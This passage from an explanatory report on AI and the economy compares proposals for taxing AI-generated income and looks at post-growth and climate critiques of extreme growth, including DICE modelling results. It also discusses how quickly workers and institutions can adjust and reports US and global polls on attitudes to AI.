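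Economists also disagree about what to tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main proposals. They expect revenue from taxes on the use of AI models to shrink relative to the economy. Software can run on any suitable computer, so once AI can do all the work, computers and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive nearly all income. Growiec and colleagues therefore favour either a basic income paid from taxes on capital or "universal basic capital", which gives everyone a share of the income from capital but does not let them sell that share.

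By contrast, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) assumes that companies that own AI models can keep charging for them, and sets this income at an eighth of output. The share could rise to a quarter or more if their market power grows. In a country that imports its AI, such as Britain, this income goes abroad as licence fees. A levy on revenue earned in the country would capture it, while taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing would mostly not. Which of the two is right depends mainly on how much AI companies compete with one another.

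Wossnig also finds that, when the owners live in the country, an income tax that pays for a basic income hardly changes wealth inequality. A wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient of wealth from about 0.63 to 0.15, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. These results don't contradict Growiec and colleagues, who look mostly at income. People can have similar incomes after tax while a few own nearly all the machines, but the rest then depend on the government to keep collecting the tax.

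AI systems might eventually own and reinvest much of what they earn. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, treat taxing them as a harvesting problem, like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. Taking more now leaves less to take later, so the best tax rate depends on how much people discount the future.

### Growth and the environment

Post-growth economists want rich countries to stop pursuing GDP growth and to aim directly at wellbeing, equality and a sustainable environment. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 paper that applied their ideas to AI, gives three reasons: economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, and growth in rich countries is slowing anyway.

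Not all of these reasons apply to extreme growth. If AI raised growth to 30%, growth would no longer be fading. The claim about income applies at any growth rate, and if it is true, explosive growth would bring rich countries little benefit. Trammell and Jones's estimate that Americans' lifetime satisfaction has not risen since 1980 is consistent with this claim, though the estimate is shaky. The environmental argument gets much stronger as growth speeds up.

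The February paper predicts that more efficient technology will be of limited help because of the rebound effect. When a factory becomes more efficient, its owners usually produce more instead of just saving resources. The paper recommends that developers treat AI as a commons, prefer AI tools to autonomous agents, and aim for good enough results instead of the maximum. It also recommends caps on resource use. If governments enforced such caps, output could grow only as far as technology reduced the resources needed for each unit, and there would seem to be little reason to limit GDP as well.

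Defenders of growth reply that output can grow while the damage shrinks, which economists call decoupling. This has happened in some countries, including Sweden, where greenhouse gas emissions have fallen by more than a third since 1990 while real GDP has roughly doubled. Sweden's emissions per unit of output have fallen by about 3.5% a year, although this doesn't count emissions from making the goods it imports. But worldwide, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about 60% since 1990 while output has grown to about two and a half times its 1990 level, so emissions per unit of output have fallen by only about 1.3% a year.

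To keep emissions constant, emissions per unit of output have to fall by 2% a year when growth is 2%, and by 23% a year when growth is 30%. Sweden has cut emissions per unit of output by more than 2% a year, but no country has sustained a rate close to 23%.

Extreme growth would at least make most equipment new quickly. After ten years at 30%, output would be 13.8 times as large, so more than 90% of equipment would be new. If the new equipment emitted a tenth as much per unit of output as the old, average emissions per unit would fall by 83%, but total emissions would still more than double if the old equipment kept running. The climate could stay stable at that growth rate only if nearly everything people built were clean from the start.

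In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) estimated the effect of more moderate growth by adding AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In their version, AI raises productivity and automates tasks, and its data centres emit more carbon than other capital. AI also reduces emissions in some applications and helps people adapt to a warmer climate. They compared a case in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did with one in which it resembles a new industrial revolution.

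| | No AI | AI like earlier information technology | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | 62 | 76 | 111 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gain lost to climate costs, weak policy | – | about 20% | about 25% |
| The same with the best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |

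The emissions and warming figures assume that climate policy stays weak. Under that assumption, AI makes climate change worse in both cases, but the economic gains are several times as large as the climate costs, and a good carbon tax removes most of those costs. Ye and colleagues also find that stricter climate policy makes more investment in AI worthwhile, because less warming protects future profits. These results support ordinary growth with a carbon tax more than extreme growth, since growth reaches only 4.1% even in the faster case.

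If output grew 30% a year, the heat released by energy use could become a problem even without carbon emissions. According to Trammell and Korinek, people now use less than 1/5,000 as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. Fifty times today's use would release heat equal to about 1% of that sunlight, which would warm the planet about half as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If energy use grew as fast as output, it would reach that level in about 200 years at 2% growth and 15 years at 30%. Nuclear reactors would add this heat, but solar panels on the ground would largely avoid the problem because they use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

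### How fast people can adjust

Many people worry less about the results of growth than about its speed. Laws, skills and institutions take time to change, and that time doesn't shrink when the economy speeds up. If a government needs five years to pass and apply a law, an economy growing at 2% a year expands by 10% in that time, while one growing at 30% nearly quadruples. Over a child's twelve years at school, the first economy grows by 27% and the second becomes 23 times as large.

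A change can happen faster without doing more total harm. Suppose a fifth of all workers have to find a new occupation and each needs three months to do so. If the change takes 40 years, about one worker in 800 is unemployed because of it at any time. If it takes four years, the figure is one in 80, but the unemployment lasts a tenth as long, so the total time out of work is the same.

The harm grows if speed makes each adjustment harder, which there is good reason to expect. When many people lose similar jobs at once, they compete for openings that other industries haven't created yet. Korinek and colleagues include this effect in their scenarios. A job search normally takes about three months, but the assumptions of their extreme scenario correspond to about thirteen, which more than quadruples total time out of work in the example.

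Slow change also lets occupations shrink through retirement. If a working life lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year, so an occupation can shrink at that rate without anyone losing a job, because young people choose different work. Over four years, only a tenth of workers retire, so at least half of those affected in the example have to change occupation in mid-career.

Governments can design some rules to keep up with growth. A basic income fixed in dollars would lose more than 90% of its value relative to average income after ten years of 30% growth, while one set as a fixed share of all income from capital would grow automatically. Governments can also slow automation, though some proposed taxes wouldn't do that. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that a fixed-percentage tax on profits doesn't change a company's best choice, because the option that earns the most before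 tax also earns the most after it. A tax on each robot or automated task would make automation less attractive.

Societies have adapted to growth far above 2% a year. Japan's economy grew by about 9% a year from the mid-1950s to 1973. South Korea's grew by more than 8% a year for three decades from the mid-1960s, and the country became a democracy during that time. China's grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after its reforms of 1978, increasing output about sixteenfold. The share of Chinese people living in cities rose from under a fifth to almost half, and hundreds of millions of people escaped extreme poverty. The growth came with serious harms, including severe pollution and tens of millions of layoffs at state-owned companies, but few people in these countries would want to undo it.

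These cases are strong evidence that growth much above 2% need not tear a society apart, but weaker evidence about growth of 30%, which would repeat China's sixteenfold rise in less than eleven years. The three countries were also catching up with richer ones, so they could copy existing technologies and laws, and schools could prepare children for jobs that already existed elsewhere. A world economy growing at 30% would have no richer country to imitate. Growth in the three countries also raised the demand for workers, whereas growth from full automation might reduce it.

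### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October, 64% of US adults said so, while 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center had reported almost the same share in February, with 63% saying AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 16% unsure (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

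These polls asked about AI, so we can't read them as votes against economic growth. Most people in the October poll thought it highly important for the government to help the economy grow. But more of them, about eight in ten, said the same about keeping AI under human control and about protecting workers. Only about half said it about promoting innovation.

Most Americans also don't seem to expect explosive growth. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. When they put the answers into their model, the median result was 5.3% growth in 2030. If the two polls reached similar people, many of those who think AI is moving too fast expect it to bring much less growth than 30%.

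Views of AI differ widely around the world. In the United States, 35% of people see its present effect on society as negative, 10% see it as positive, and most see it as mixed, according to Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Ipsos's 32-country survey for 2026 found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Many people in Asia have benefited from rapid growth, which might explain some of their enthusiasm, but it can't explain the similar mood in Latin America, where growth has mostly been slow for decades.
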